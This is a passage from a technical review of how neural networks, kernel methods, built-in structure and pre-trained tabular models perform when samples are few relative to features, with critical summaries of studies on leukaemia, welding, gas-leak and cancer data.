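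The experiment used about 38 training images per input, so it doesn't directly test learning from tables with fewer samples than features. It does test an assumption of the theorem, though. A rotation-invariant method could in principle exploit the fact that images look different after a rotation of their pixels, but ordinary gradient descent evidently didn't.

Yes-or-no labels cause the same problem even if nobody makes a labelling error. A patient's measurements may imply a 70% chance of relapse, but the table records only whether the patient relapsed. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies labels drawn at random from such probabilities. The probabilities follow a logistic model with s relevant features, and the features are independent and normally distributed.

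If the labels were the probabilities themselves, a rotation-invariant method could recover the model exactly once n exceeded p. With yes-or-no labels, its excess error is at least of order

(p − 1)/n

even when n is well above p. Here the excess error is the amount by which the average logistic loss, the usual error measure for predicted probabilities, exceeds the lowest possible value. Sparse methods can reach an excess error of order (s log p)/n, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chain network stopped at the right time does too.

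Their theorem for the chain network is weaker than this rate implies. Under their assumptions, the bound includes about 0.004 of excess loss that doesn't shrink as n grows. The theorem also requires about 230,000 samples for five equal effects among 50 features. But in their simulations with those 50 features and only 1,000 samples, the chain network had a lower error than ordinary logistic regression when both stopped early. As they added features, the errors grew in line with the two rates. The lower bound for rotation-invariant methods doesn't depend on the chain network, so the theorem's limitations don't affect it.

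### Very wide networks as ridge regression on fixed features

The lower bounds above apply to linear targets, but people usually choose a network to capture curves and interactions. The number of samples needed for that depends on whether training substantially changes the network's hidden units.

In a very wide network with the usual scaling of its starting weights, it may not. So many weights share the work that each needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights:

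f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Δ·φ(x)

where w₀ holds the starting weights, Δ holds the changes and φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. The entries of φ(x) are nonlinear in x, but they stay fixed during training. Gradient descent from Δ = 0 therefore finds the minimum-norm solution for these new features, and a penalty on Δ gives ridge regression.

As in the earlier formula for wide tables, the fit needs only the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′) between samples. The function that computes these inner products is called a kernel, and ridge regression using it is called kernel ridge regression.

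In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what these methods can learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. With p features and between p^ℓ and p^(ℓ+1) samples, not too close to either end, a rotation-invariant kernel method can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel ridge regression reaches this limit. With 1,000 features, a linear target therefore needs more than about a thousand samples, a quadratic one more than a million and a cubic one more than a billion. Below 1,000 samples, ℓ is zero and the method learns little more than the mean label.

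These thresholds roughly match the number of terms to estimate. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 squares and pairwise products. A rotation-invariant kernel does not favor some of these terms over others, so it has to learn them all.

The kernel also shows why the nonlinear part disappears. For inputs on a sphere, it depends only on the cosine of the angle between two samples. For two unrelated samples with 1,000 features, this cosine is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. Its square is about 0.001 and its cube about 0.00003, so the kernel's quadratic and higher terms hardly affect the similarity between different samples. For a sample compared with itself, the cosine is 1, so every term contributes. The higher terms therefore add mostly to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as a ridge penalty does.

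With n proportional to p, the result is close to linear ridge regression with an extra penalty. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) also finds that kernel methods in this regime are no better than linear models, and attributes this to how uniformly the inputs fill the space. Real features, however, are usually correlated. If most of their variance lies along 15 directions, those directions have only 120 squares and pairwise products, and a few hundred samples may be enough to learn a quadratic relationship among them.

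Better fixed features don't solve the problem of the single relevant feature either. Warmuth and colleagues used each of the p columns of a Hadamard matrix in turn as the target, and allowed any fixed transformation of the inputs, even one that isn't rotation-invariant. Gradient descent from zero on a linear model of the transformed inputs still has an average error of at least 1 − n/p across the p targets. For each target, the fitted coefficients are a weighted sum of the same n transformed samples, so the predictions for all p targets span at most n dimensions, while the targets themselves are perpendicular and span p. A fixed transformation can make some targets easier to learn, but only by making others harder.

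### What learning features can add

A network learns features when training changes what its hidden units respond to. Defilippis and colleagues analyse a network simple enough for exact formulas, in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The network can represent any target that is a sum of such squares.

If such a target depends on three directions in a space of 1,000 features, three hidden units with 1,000 weights each can represent it, so there are about 3,000 numbers to learn instead of 500,500. This works without knowing the number of directions in advance, because weight decay on a large number of hidden units favours solutions that use few directions, much as a lasso penalty favours solutions that use few features.

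The formula for this quadratic network is nearly the same as the one for the chain network, with n/p in place of n. With 1,000 features, the quadratic network therefore learns roughly as much from 100,000 samples as a chain network learns from 100 on a comparable target, ignoring constants. A method with fixed features would need about a million samples to learn much of the quadratic network's target. In this example, learning features reduces the number of samples needed from the order of p² to a moderate multiple of p.

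That is a large reduction in the number of samples needed, but it doesn't help with tables that have fewer samples than features. With 200 patients and 20,000 uncorrelated genes, n/p is 0.01, and the formulas predict no useful learning. The quadratic network is also rotation-invariant, so it gains no advantage when a relevant direction is a single gene.

Too little weight decay produces an error peak here too, when n is close to p², or about a million samples for 1,000 features. Defilippis and colleagues obtained these results by applying equations from statistical physics beyond the range where proofs exist. Their simulations agreed closely with the results. The analysis assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed.

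### When the lower bounds don't apply

The disadvantage disappears if the target is dense and has no special relation to the axes. In the normally distributed problem above, a rotation-invariant method has the same expected error whatever the direction of the true coefficients. If that direction is random, no method can have an average error below (1 − n/p)².

Correlated features can also help, as they do for ridge regression, if the signal lies along directions in which the data vary strongly. In a two-feature example by Warmuth and colleagues (2024), gradient descent headed towards a sparse target when the relevant feature also had the largest variance, but not after they rotated the inputs.

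Some common training choices break rotation invariance. The starting weights must come from a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged, which rules out independent uniform draws. Standardising each feature also breaks the invariance because it depends on the axes, but it doesn't make the relevant features stand out, so there is no reason to expect it to help with a sparse target.

Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as AdaGrad and Adam, also depend on the axes, as Li and colleagues point out. Many networks for tables are trained with Adam, so the theorems don't strictly cover them. But depending on the axes isn't enough to make a method good at sparse targets. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients, so weights with small gradients get relatively larger steps. In the example with effects of 1 and 0.1,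 AdaGrad's first steps for the relevant and irrelevant coefficients are about equally large, whereas plain gradient descent moves the relevant one ten times as far.

Warmuth and colleagues confirmed this for linear models in 2024. AdaGrad followed a path that curved away from the sparse target, and it fit noise before signal. They left open whether the same happens in networks with hidden layers.

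An absolute-value penalty on the first-layer weights breaks the invariance more usefully, because it can remove an input from the network, as the lasso does in a linear model.

Another option is to rescale the features by their apparent importance. Warmuth and colleagues analyse "priming", a two-stage method that fits least squares, multiplies each feature by its own coefficient and then runs ridge regression on the rescaled features. In effect, this divides the ridge penalty on each coefficient by the square of its first estimate, so in the example with 1,001 features, the penalty is 100 times as large for the irrelevant features as for the relevant one. With a well-chosen λ, the excess error falls from 0.91 to about 0.05. Their guarantee for this method assumes at least as many samples as features. With fewer samples than features, the first-stage coefficients are much less reliable, because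 the minimum-norm solution spreads the signal over many features.

### Covariance-aware weight decay on leukaemia data

Other researchers have changed the penalty to account for correlations among features. Qasim and Javed (2026), in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, add a term to weight decay that penalises weights more strongly along directions in which the data vary more. They combine this covariance term with either a squared or an absolute-value penalty.

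They tested six versions on a leukaemia dataset with 64 samples from five classes and about 22,000 gene-expression features. Before training, they kept the 2,000 genes most strongly associated with the classes. The network had two hidden layers of eight and four units. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the five classes. The last column gives the mean squared error in a simulation with 500 samples and 2,000 features. They kept a quarter of those samples for testing, and 100 of the features affected the label linearly.

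| Penalty on the weights | Leukaemia accuracy | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 105.8 |
| Squared | 86.6% | 90.7 |
| Absolute-value | 96.7% | 54.7 |
| Squared and absolute-value | 91.8% | 55.1 |
| Covariance and squared | 97.2% | 100.5 |
| Covariance and absolute-value | 96.7% | 52.3 |

On the leukaemia data, the covariance term raised the accuracy of ordinary weight decay by more than ten percentage points. But the absolute-value penalty alone did almost as well. The remaining difference of 0.5 points is much smaller than the variation of about two points between repeated runs. The accuracies are probably all too high, because Qasim and Javed describe choosing the genes before cross-validation. If they used all 64 samples for this, the labels of the test samples influenced the choice.

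In the simulation, the covariance term with a squared penalty did worse than ordinary weight decay, and both did far worse than any version with an absolute-value penalty. Qasim and Javed attribute this to the lack of a sparse penalty, and the algebra supports this explanation. When the inputs rotate, their covariance matrix rotates with them, so the covariance term doesn't favour the original features. In a linear model with the covariance taken from the input features, the method is equivalent to ridge regression followed by shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor, so it can't separate relevant from irrelevant features.

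This makes the leukaemia result harder to interpret. The gain may come from an interaction between the covariance term and the network's nonlinear units, or from the earlier gene selection, which discarded more than 90% of the features. That selection also breaks rotation invariance, because it ranks the original features one at a time.

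## How many samples does built-in structure save?

When built-in structure matches the target exactly, it can cut the number of samples needed from the order of p² to a few. When the match is only approximate, structure saves samples up to a crossover sample size and reduces accuracy beyond it. A badly matched structure may not help at any sample size. Most of the tests described here have more samples than features, so they are only indirect evidence about wide tables.

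### What each kind of structure rules out

Suppose a network layer turns 1,000 measurements, arranged in a ring, into 1,000 outputs. The table shows how many weights the layer has to learn under different assumptions.

| Structure | Weights | Models it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | None |
| Local connections, five inputs per output | 5,000 | Outputs that depend directly on distant features |
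| Local connections with shared weights | 5 | Also, outputs that respond differently to the same pattern in different places |
| Graph with three neighbours per feature | 4,000 | Outputs that depend directly on features without a link |

Stacked local layers can still combine distant features. Each layer extends the reach by two places on either side, so connecting opposite sides of this ring would take 250 layers. Convolutional networks need fewer layers because they use pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs into one number.

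In a graph over genes, links might join genes whose proteins interact. Many graph networks also share weights across features, with one weight for the feature itself and one for all its neighbours. The layer in the table would then have only two weights.

A physical equation restricts the form of the relationship between inputs and output. For example, the cross-section of a weld may equal a constant times the melting rate divided by the travel speed, which leaves only the constant to estimate. Every model the equation allows predicts that doubling the speed at the same melting rate halves the cross-section.

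A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any of these structured networks, but ordinary training rarely finds the necessary weights from a small dataset.

### A constant number of samples against order p²

Li and colleagues built a task that shows how large the saving can be. The p features are independent and normally distributed with variance one. The label is 1 if the squares of the first half of the features add up to more than those of the second half, and −1 otherwise. For example, the sample (1, 2, 0, 1) has the label 1 because 1² + 2² = 5 is more than 0² + 1² = 1.

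A suitable convolutional network squares every feature and adds up the squares within each half. It then has to learn only a threshold and a weight for each of the two sums. The number of samples it needs depends on the accuracy required but not on p.

A fully connected network with the usual normal starting weights and gradient descent needs a number of samples of order p². The proof uses its rotation invariance and has three steps:

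1. As in Ng's proof, the network must do equally well on every rotated version of the task. In a rotated version, the label compares the spread along one set of p/2 directions with the spread along the others. The inputs look the same after any rotation, so only the labels can reveal which version is the true one.
2. Li and colleagues count the versions that clearly disagree with one another. They describe a family of them by rotations in p/2 dimensions, which have (p/2)(p/2 − 1)/2 free angles. The number of distinguishable versions grows exponentially with the number of angles.
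3. Each label carries at most one bit of information. The number of labels must therefore be at least about the logarithm of the number of versions, which is proportional to the number of angles.

For 1,000 features there are 124,750 angles, so the network needs on the order of 100,000 samples, up to an unspecified constant. Learning features doesn't help here as it did for the quadratic targets in the previous section, because this target depends equally on all directions and those depended on only three.

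A regression version of the result has explicit constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squared features, with unknown weights and no noise. When p is 1,000, a rotation-invariant method needs at least 250,749 samples to bring the squared error down to half the mean squared label for every choice of weights, while a convolutional network needs at most 1,000. Ordinary linear regression on the squared features would do just as well as the convolutional network, so the saving in this version comes from using the original axes, not from sharing weights across positions.

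The order-p² result has other limits. It concerns the samples needed to reach some fixed, low error rate whose value the theorem doesn't give, so a fully connected network might beat guessing with far fewer samples. The convolutional network also has the right halves and the squaring built in. If the two groups of features were scattered at random, pooling neighbours would mix them together.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each input had 3,072 features, the colour values of a 32 × 32 image. They labelled each input by whether its first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than its second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones, on both random inputs and photographs.

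### Sparse methods ignore position

The lasso can favour individual features, but its predictions stay the same if we shuffle the columns in the same way for training and test samples. This is also true of fully connected networks trained with Adam from independent, identically distributed starting weights.

Li and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound for all such methods. Each sample is a row of p black pixels with two white ones, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or separated by one pixel.

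Suppose pixels 41 and 42 are black in every training image. Swapping these two columns leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns a test image with white pixels 40 and 41 into one with white pixels 40 and 42. The two images have different labels, so a method that ignores column order can't favour the correct answer for both.

Such a method needs at least p/10 samples, or 2,000 for 20,000 pixels, to bring the average error rate down to one quarter. A two-layer convolutional network has a 95% chance of learning the task perfectly from seven images, however long the row is. When measurements have a meaningful order, such as positions along a chromosome or frequencies in a spectrum, the lasso therefore ignores information that a structured model can use.

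### When a symmetry holds only approximately

Real data rarely obey a symmetry exactly. *The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which the harm from a slightly wrong assumption can be calculated.

The input and output are each a ring of p values, and each output value is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus noise with variance σ². In a shift-symmetric map, shifting the input by one place shifts the output by one place, so every output uses the same p weights, shifted along the ring. An unrestricted map has p² separate weights.

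The true map is a shift-symmetric map plus a deviation whose squared weights sum to ε². The inputs are independent with variance one, so the excess error, summed over the p outputs, equals the sum of squared errors in the map's p² entries.

Without sharing, least squares estimates each weight with a variance of about σ²/n, so the total error is about

σ²p²/n

With sharing, each weight appears in all p outputs, so n samples supply np equations for only p weights. The variance of each weight falls to about σ²/(np). Each of the p weights counts p times in the total, which gives σ²p/n. The shared map can't represent the deviation, so its error is about

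ε² + σ²p/n

The two errors are equal at the crossover sample size

n* = σ²p(p − 1)/ε²

With p = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, this is about 206 samples. The table compares the errors on both sides of the crossover. Its last column shows the errors for a soft version of sharing, explained below.

| Samples | Shared weights | Separate weights | Soft sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
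| 206 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Wrongly assuming a shared map roughly halves the error with 100 samples but nearly doubles it with 400. Collecting more data hardly helps, because the shared map's error can't fall below 0.16.

The p² in the formula comes partly from adding up the errors of all the outputs. If v = ε²/p is the deviation's variance per output, the crossover is at (p − 1)σ²/v samples. In the example, σ² is about 19 times v, so the crossover is at about 19 × 11 samples. If the noise and the deviation per output stay the same, the crossover sample size grows linearly with p.

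In simulations by Mohammad and colleagues, the separate weights became more accurate than the shared ones at a median of 224 samples. For normally distributed inputs, the exact formula for least-squares error has n − p − 1 in place of n, which moves the predicted crossover to about 219. The match was much worse at p = 16 and ε = 0.2, where the predicted crossover was 1,500 samples and the measured one was 990. Mohammad and colleagues attribute this to small-sample effects, but those should make the crossover later than predicted, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

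Ridge regression on the separate weights is a fairer comparison for sharing. If we take the squared weights of the symmetric part to sum to 1, as Mohammad and colleagues do, then by the earlier formula for tuned ridge, ridge would overtake sharing at roughly 180 samples. Part of the apparent benefit of structure therefore comes from comparing it with an unpenalised model.

### Sharing with fewer samples than features

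The approximation for separate weights fails when n is near or below p, as does unpenalised least squares. Even then, almost any single sample is enough to determine the shared map, because it gives 12 equations for the map's 12 weights.

With six samples, half the number of features, the shared map in the example has an error of about 0.8. The minimum-norm solution for separate weights has an error of about 4.2, tuned ridge has an error of about 1.0, and always predicting zero gives 1.16. Sharing is still the best of these methods, but six noisy samples are too few to estimate even the shared weights well.

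### Partial and soft sharing

Mohammad and colleagues show that sharing weights between only some positions never gives the lowest expected error if the deviation has no pattern of its own. Such a compromise might share weights only across shifts of four places, which leaves 48 weights, compared with 12 for full sharing and 144 for none.

Suppose we free a fraction s of the p(p − 1) weights that full sharing removes. On average this captures a fraction s of a patternless deviation, so the error is about

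ε²(1 − s) + σ²[p + s p(p − 1)]/n

This is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at one end. With 48 weights, the error is 0.24 at 100 samples and 0.15 at 400, between the two extremes both times. A small-sample correction raises the middle of the line and strengthens the conclusion. (The main text calls this correction convex, but its formula is concave, and the argument needs it to be.)

Partial sharing helps when the deviation has a pattern. In another simulation, most of the deviation repeated every three places. The formulas imply that sharing across shifts of three places is best between about 50 and 4,200 samples. In the experiments, it was best at the tested sizes from 80 to 2,500. Full sharing was better below that range, and separate weights were better above it.

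Soft sharing works even without a pattern. We can estimate the deviation by least squares and then shrink it towards zero, as ridge regression shrinks coefficients. If V = σ²p(p − 1)/n is the variance of the estimated deviation, the best factor is ε²/(ε² + V), and the total error is

σ²p/n + ε²V/(ε² + V)

In the example, this error is lower than that of either extreme at every sample size, and near the crossover it is slightly more than half as large. This supports Wilson's case for soft preferences over hard restrictions. In practice we would have to estimate ε from the data, which would reduce the gain.

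The crossover also appears in nonlinear networks. Mohammad and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 12 inputs on targets with ε = 0.4. With 50 samples, the network with full sharing had an error of 0.04 and the unrestricted network had an error of 1.06. With 800 samples, the errors were 0.024 and 0.032 respectively, and with 3,200 they were 0.023 and 0.011. In all these runs, n was above p.

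### Graphs that break a function into small parts

A graph can describe how a target function combines its inputs in steps. Suppose a label depends on eight features through a tree of two-input functions. Four functions each take a pair of features, two combine the results in pairs, and one produces the label. If we divided each input's range into ten intervals, a table of one eight-input function would have 100 million cells, while tables of the seven two-input functions would have 700 in total. Learning the seven functions is harder than filling in 700 cells, because the data don't include the intermediate results.

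In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) tested how much of this advantage networks can achieve. They trained on 512 to 32,768 samples for most targets, with 8 to 32 features, so n was always well above p. They compared fully connected networks with networks whose connections followed the true graph, and with a method that learns its connections during training.

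The networks with the true graph needed the fewest samples. The method with learned connections places every unit in a three-dimensional space and connects only nearby units, and training adjusts both the units' positions and the weights. On a tree like the one above, it closed about half of the gap between the fully connected networks and those with the true graph. Over 32 randomly drawn graphs, its error, averaged across sample sizes on a logarithmic scale, was 27% below that of fully connected networks. Replacing the learned connections with fixed, random sparse ones made the results worse.

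Fully connected networks did better when the target was one function of all eight features at once. But adding 24 irrelevant features reversed this result, probably because the learned connections can cut them off. Zhou and colleagues used another 4,096 labelled samples to choose each method's settings, so a laboratory with 512 samples in total could not reproduce the experiment.

Experts can also draw the graph. In *Graph-Structured Hyperdimensional Computing for Data-Efficient and Explainable Process–Structure–Property Prediction*, Ge, Vellore and colleagues (2026) predicted whether laser-printed silver structures had high or low electrical resistance. They had 58 usable samples and 25 features, which they grouped into printing settings, chemical composition and pore shapes. Their model represents each group as a long vector and combines the vectors according to the graph.

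Over 1,000 random splits, the model's average accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 88.5% for a support vector machine, the best of the other methods. Each test set had about 12 samples, so the difference is less than one prediction per split. Accuracy also varied by about eight percentage points between splits.

Four harder tests each held out all samples made with one laser power or one line spacing, leaving 28 to 30 training samples, only slightly more than the 25 features. The graph model tied with the best competitor in three tests and beat it by one correct prediction in the other. The best competitor differed from test to test, which makes the comparison demanding, but the results show no large benefit from the graph.

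### A learned graph that never caught up

A graph can describe one aspect of a system accurately and still be wrong for the prediction task. Tan Jerome and Wang (2026), in *Edge Accuracy Is Not Enough*, simulated hydrogen leaks in an underground car park and trained networks to locate the leak from 15 sensors. Each sensor supplies a reading and three coordinates, so p is 60. (If the sensors never move, only 15 of these inputs vary.)

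They compared four networks. One was an ordinary fully connected network. The other three set up 64 points in the car park and gave each point a weighted combination of the sensor signals, but they chose the weights differently:

- The learned-graph network used links from a separate model trained to predict how gas readings change over time.
- The distance-based network used weights that fall with distance, on a scale of four metres taken from the physics of gas spreading.
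- The attention network learned the weights from the leak locations themselves, without a fixed graph.

The table gives the typical location error in metres.

| Training leaks | Fully connected | Learned graph | Distance-based | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| 150 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 5.5 |

In the first three rows, n is below p. At every sample size, the learned graph did better than the fully connected network but much worse than attention. Its error did not fall with more data, just as the error of the shared map stops falling once the deviation ε² dominates. The four networks ranked in the same order in a second simulation, which used sound sources instead of leaks.

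Tan Jerome and Wang proved that a sparse graph reduces the number of samples needed even if many of its links are wrong. With 15 sensors and three correct links for each, the theorem allows for almost 180 wrong links. But it only bounds the number of samples needed to find the best model the graph allows, and that model may still be poor. A graph of which readings change together may not show which sensors best reveal the source.

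They suggest checking how much a candidate graph overlaps with the links that attention learns from a small part of the data. The learned graph overlapped by 6% and the distance-based graph by 31%. But a graph built from mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, overlapped by 37% and did no better than the fully connected network. A nearly complete graph built from correlations overlapped almost perfectly and did worse. Overlap therefore seems an unreliable check.

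Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The other three networks apply the same encoder to every sensor, but the fully connected network lacks this as well as the graph, so its larger error isn't due only to the missing graph. And the 180 simulated leaks came from only 12 locations, most of which would appear in both the training and the test data. The attention network may partly have learned to recognise these locations, which would be less useful in a real car park.

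### Physical equations with 60 welds

In *π-Net*, Dhalpe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) tested physical equations on 60 real welds. They predicted a weld's cross-section from four settings: voltage, wire feed rate, travel speed and the distance between the contact tip and the metal. The dataset therefore has 15 samples per feature.

Their equations describe how energy moves from the electric arc to the melting wire and then to the deposited metal, but they contain five unknown coefficients. A machine-learning model predicts these coefficients from the settings, within physically plausible limits, and the equations use them to calculate a cross-section. Because the coefficients can vary from weld to weld, the equations rule out predictions too far from the physical formula but don't fix the exact relationship between the settings and the cross-section.

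The table gives R², the share of the variation in cross-section that each model explained on held-out welds.

| Model | 48 training welds, alone | 48, with equations | 30 training welds, alone | 30, with equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.821 |
| Small fully connected network | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Transformer | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.679 | 0.825 |

The equations helped every model, and they helped the lasso and the transformer most when data were scarce. All three models with equations did better with 30 training welds than any model without them did with 48. The gain for the small fully connected network is less certain. Without equations it scored 0.832 with 45 training welds, higher than with 48, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to the choice of split.

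Dhalpe and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to the equations. But the equations include the electric current, which isn't one of the four settings and which the paper describes as known or measured. If they measured the current for each weld, the models with equations had extra information. Giving the other models the current as a fifth input would show whether that information contributed to the gains.

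### The right neighbours and the wrong ones

Built-in structure usually reduces the number of weights, so a test of its value should compare models with the same number of weights. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) made this comparison in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, using networks that process sounds and video over time. In the structured version, each unit received inputs from one region of the sensory data, such as neighbouring sound frequencies. In the control version, each unit received about the same number of inputs, chosen at random.

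One task was to recognise spoken digits from 700 frequency channels, with about 6,500 training recordings. Another was to recognise hand gestures from 65,536 inputs that signal movement in eight directions at different places. Only about 940 recordings were available for training, so n was far below p. (The speech task also has fewer samples than inputs if we count each of a recording's 500 time steps separately.)

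The structured networks were more accurate on both tasks at every network size tested. When Adorante and colleagues scrambled the order of the frequencies or the positions of the pixels before wiring up the units, the advantage disappeared. Scrambling didn't change the number of connections, so the benefit came from grouping related inputs.

The grouping also had to suit the task. Grouping inputs by direction of movement helped with gestures, but grouping them by position did not. The opposite was true for recognising objects in recordings where every picture moved the same way, so movement carried no information about the object. The version of that task grouped by position had 8,000 training recordings and 8,192 inputs.

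On the speech task, networks in which every unit received all 700 channels overfitted and did worse than the structured networks. A sparse penalty on the absolute values of their input weights improved them, and many units came to rely on a limited band of frequencies, but the networks remained less accurate than the structured ones.

The advantage shrank as each unit was given more internal memory variables. With enough of them, the randomly wired networks caught up on speech. On gestures, where there were far fewer recordings than inputs, a smaller gap remained even with the most memory variables tested.

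## Can pre-training make up for missing samples?

Pre-training can replace some missing samples if the new task resembles the datasets the network trained on. In tests on two brain-imaging cohorts, it helped about as much as having roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many subjects when there were 20 or fewer, but it didn't help once there were about 200. On cancer data, pre-trained networks were on average more accurate than tuned linear models, but on many tasks the margin was small.

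### How a prior-fitted network works

The training of a prior-fitted network on synthetic datasets repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random data-generating process, which is a rule for producing features and labels.
2. Generate a dataset from this process and split it into labelled rows and test rows with hidden labels.
3. Give both parts to the transformer, which returns a probability for each possible label of each test row.
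4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probabilities it gives to the true labels.
5. Start again with a new process.

After training on many thousands or millions of datasets, the network's weights stay fixed. They hold a general procedure for turning a labelled table into predictions. To use it on a real table, the researcher supplies patients with known diagnoses as the labelled rows and new patients as the test rows. The network then predicts the new patients' diagnoses in one pass.

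TabOmics, a model by López-García and colleagues, represents each cell of the table as a vector of 192 numbers. Each of its 12 layers combines information first across the features in a row, then across the rows in a column. Test rows receive information from the labelled rows but not from each other, so the prediction for one patient doesn't depend on which other patients are in the test set.

Barbano and Wassermann (2026), in *BrainPFN*, derive what this training aims at. Let D be the labelled table, x a new case with label y, and φ a data-generating process. The loss in step 4 is lowest on average when the network's output equals

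P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, φ) P(φ | D)

where the sum runs over all processes that step 1 can draw. This is the Bayesian prediction. It averages the predictions of all the processes and gives more weight to those that explain the labelled rows well. Computing the sum directly is usually impossible, but a large enough network can learn to approximate it.

### The synthetic datasets are the inductive bias

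In the earlier example, the samples (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both have label 1, and the task is to predict the label of (1, 0, 0). Suppose one network trains on datasets in which all three coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. The best prediction it can make is 0.32, the same as ridge regression with λ = 0.1.

A second network trains on datasets in which the label equals a single feature, chosen at random, plus the same noise. In the two real samples, the third feature matches both labels, while each of the others differs from one label by 1. The formula gives the third feature a weight of 98.7% and the other two 0.7% each, so the best prediction for (1, 0, 0) is 0.007. Both networks could have the same architecture and receive the same real samples, but their predictions differ because they trained on different synthetic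 datasets.

Most networks for tables train on data from much more varied processes. TabOmics generates its tables from random graphs, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that point to it. Some of the variables become features and one becomes the label. The model trained on 2.46 million of these tables, which took about 2.4 days on one graphics processor. *TabPFN-3*, a report by the company Prior Labs on its own model, describes a similar method that also includes spatial patterns, changes over time and test cases outside the range of the labelled ones.

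These networks can favour individual features, as the lasso does, because each cell of a table enters the network separately and the synthetic labels depend on particular variables. But López-García and colleagues put the columns of their synthetic tables in random order, which does not train TabOmics to treat neighbouring columns as related.

### Two ways to handle thousands of features

TabPFNv2, a widely used prior-fitted network from 2025, worked best with up to 500 features. Kolberg and colleagues argued that this was because it had never been trained on wide tables. They trained it for another 10,000 steps on artificially widened tables to create TabPFN-Wide.

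They start with a synthetic table of 50 to 350 features and 40 to 400 rows, then add features to bring the total to as many as 5,000 in the main version. Each new numerical feature is a random weighted sum of a few original features plus noise. If there are 100 original features and each has a 2% chance of being included, a new feature combines two of them on average, and about 13% of the new features contain only noise. They leave out the original features in half of the cases, so the network has to recover that information from the new ones.

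A widened table may have 5,000 columns, but apart from the noise, they vary in at most 350 directions. Pre-training therefore suits the network to tables with heavily correlated features, where ridge regression can also work with few samples. Kolberg and colleagues found that including each original column with a probability of 2% gave correlations most like those in real gene-expression data.

Widening didn't reduce accuracy on 21 ordinary datasets with up to 500 features. But the same training didn't improve TabICL, a network that compresses each row into a short summary before comparing rows. TabPFN-3 also compresses rows, and handles wide tables differently.

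TabPFN-3 runs the same network several times on different subsets of the features and averages the predictions. By default, each run receives at most 200 features. A table with 20,000 genes therefore needs 100 runs to include every gene once, and 32 runs cover at most 6,400 genes.

Small subsets keep the number of features in each run close to what the network handles well, but they can separate features that matter only in combination. If 100 runs divide 20,000 genes at random, two given genes have about a 1% chance of being in the same run. An important gene also influences only one of the 100 averaged predictions. This matters less when genes are correlated, because other runs are likely to contain a substitute. Some runs also receive the table's main directions of variation, which combine information from many features.

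López-García and colleagues tested how many more features networks can handle than they saw in training. They gave TabPFN-Wide and TabOmics 50 labelled samples with three, five or seven relevant features, then added irrelevant features. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

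With up to 5,000 features, the two networks did about equally well, and at 5,000 both had an AUROC of about 0.7. With 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide fell to 0.484, no better than guessing, while TabOmics still reached about 0.64. TabOmics had trained on tables with at most 3,350 features, so the width of the training tables alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Cancer data without a linear baseline

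Kolberg and colleagues tested TabPFN-Wide by having it classify the subtypes of five cancers. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the subtypes. Each dataset has between 244 and 671 patients. The feature counts listed with these results, from 14,229 to 18,614, correspond to gene expression.

| Cancer | TabPFN-Wide | TabPFNv2 | Random forest | XGBoost | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.971 | 0.733 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
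| Colon | 0.954 | 0.710 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| Glioblastoma | 0.962 | 0.794 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| Low-grade glioma | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Ovarian | 0.981 | 0.836 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.970 |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and RealMLP is a fully connected network with carefully chosen default settings. TabPFN-Wide had the highest AUROC in four of the five rows, but its lead over the best conventional method was below 0.01 except on colon cancer. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN-Wide on breast cancer, as was RealMLP on colon cancer. On 15 other wide datasets, TabPFN-Wide won 92% of its pairwise comparisons with the other methods. None of these tests included a linear model.

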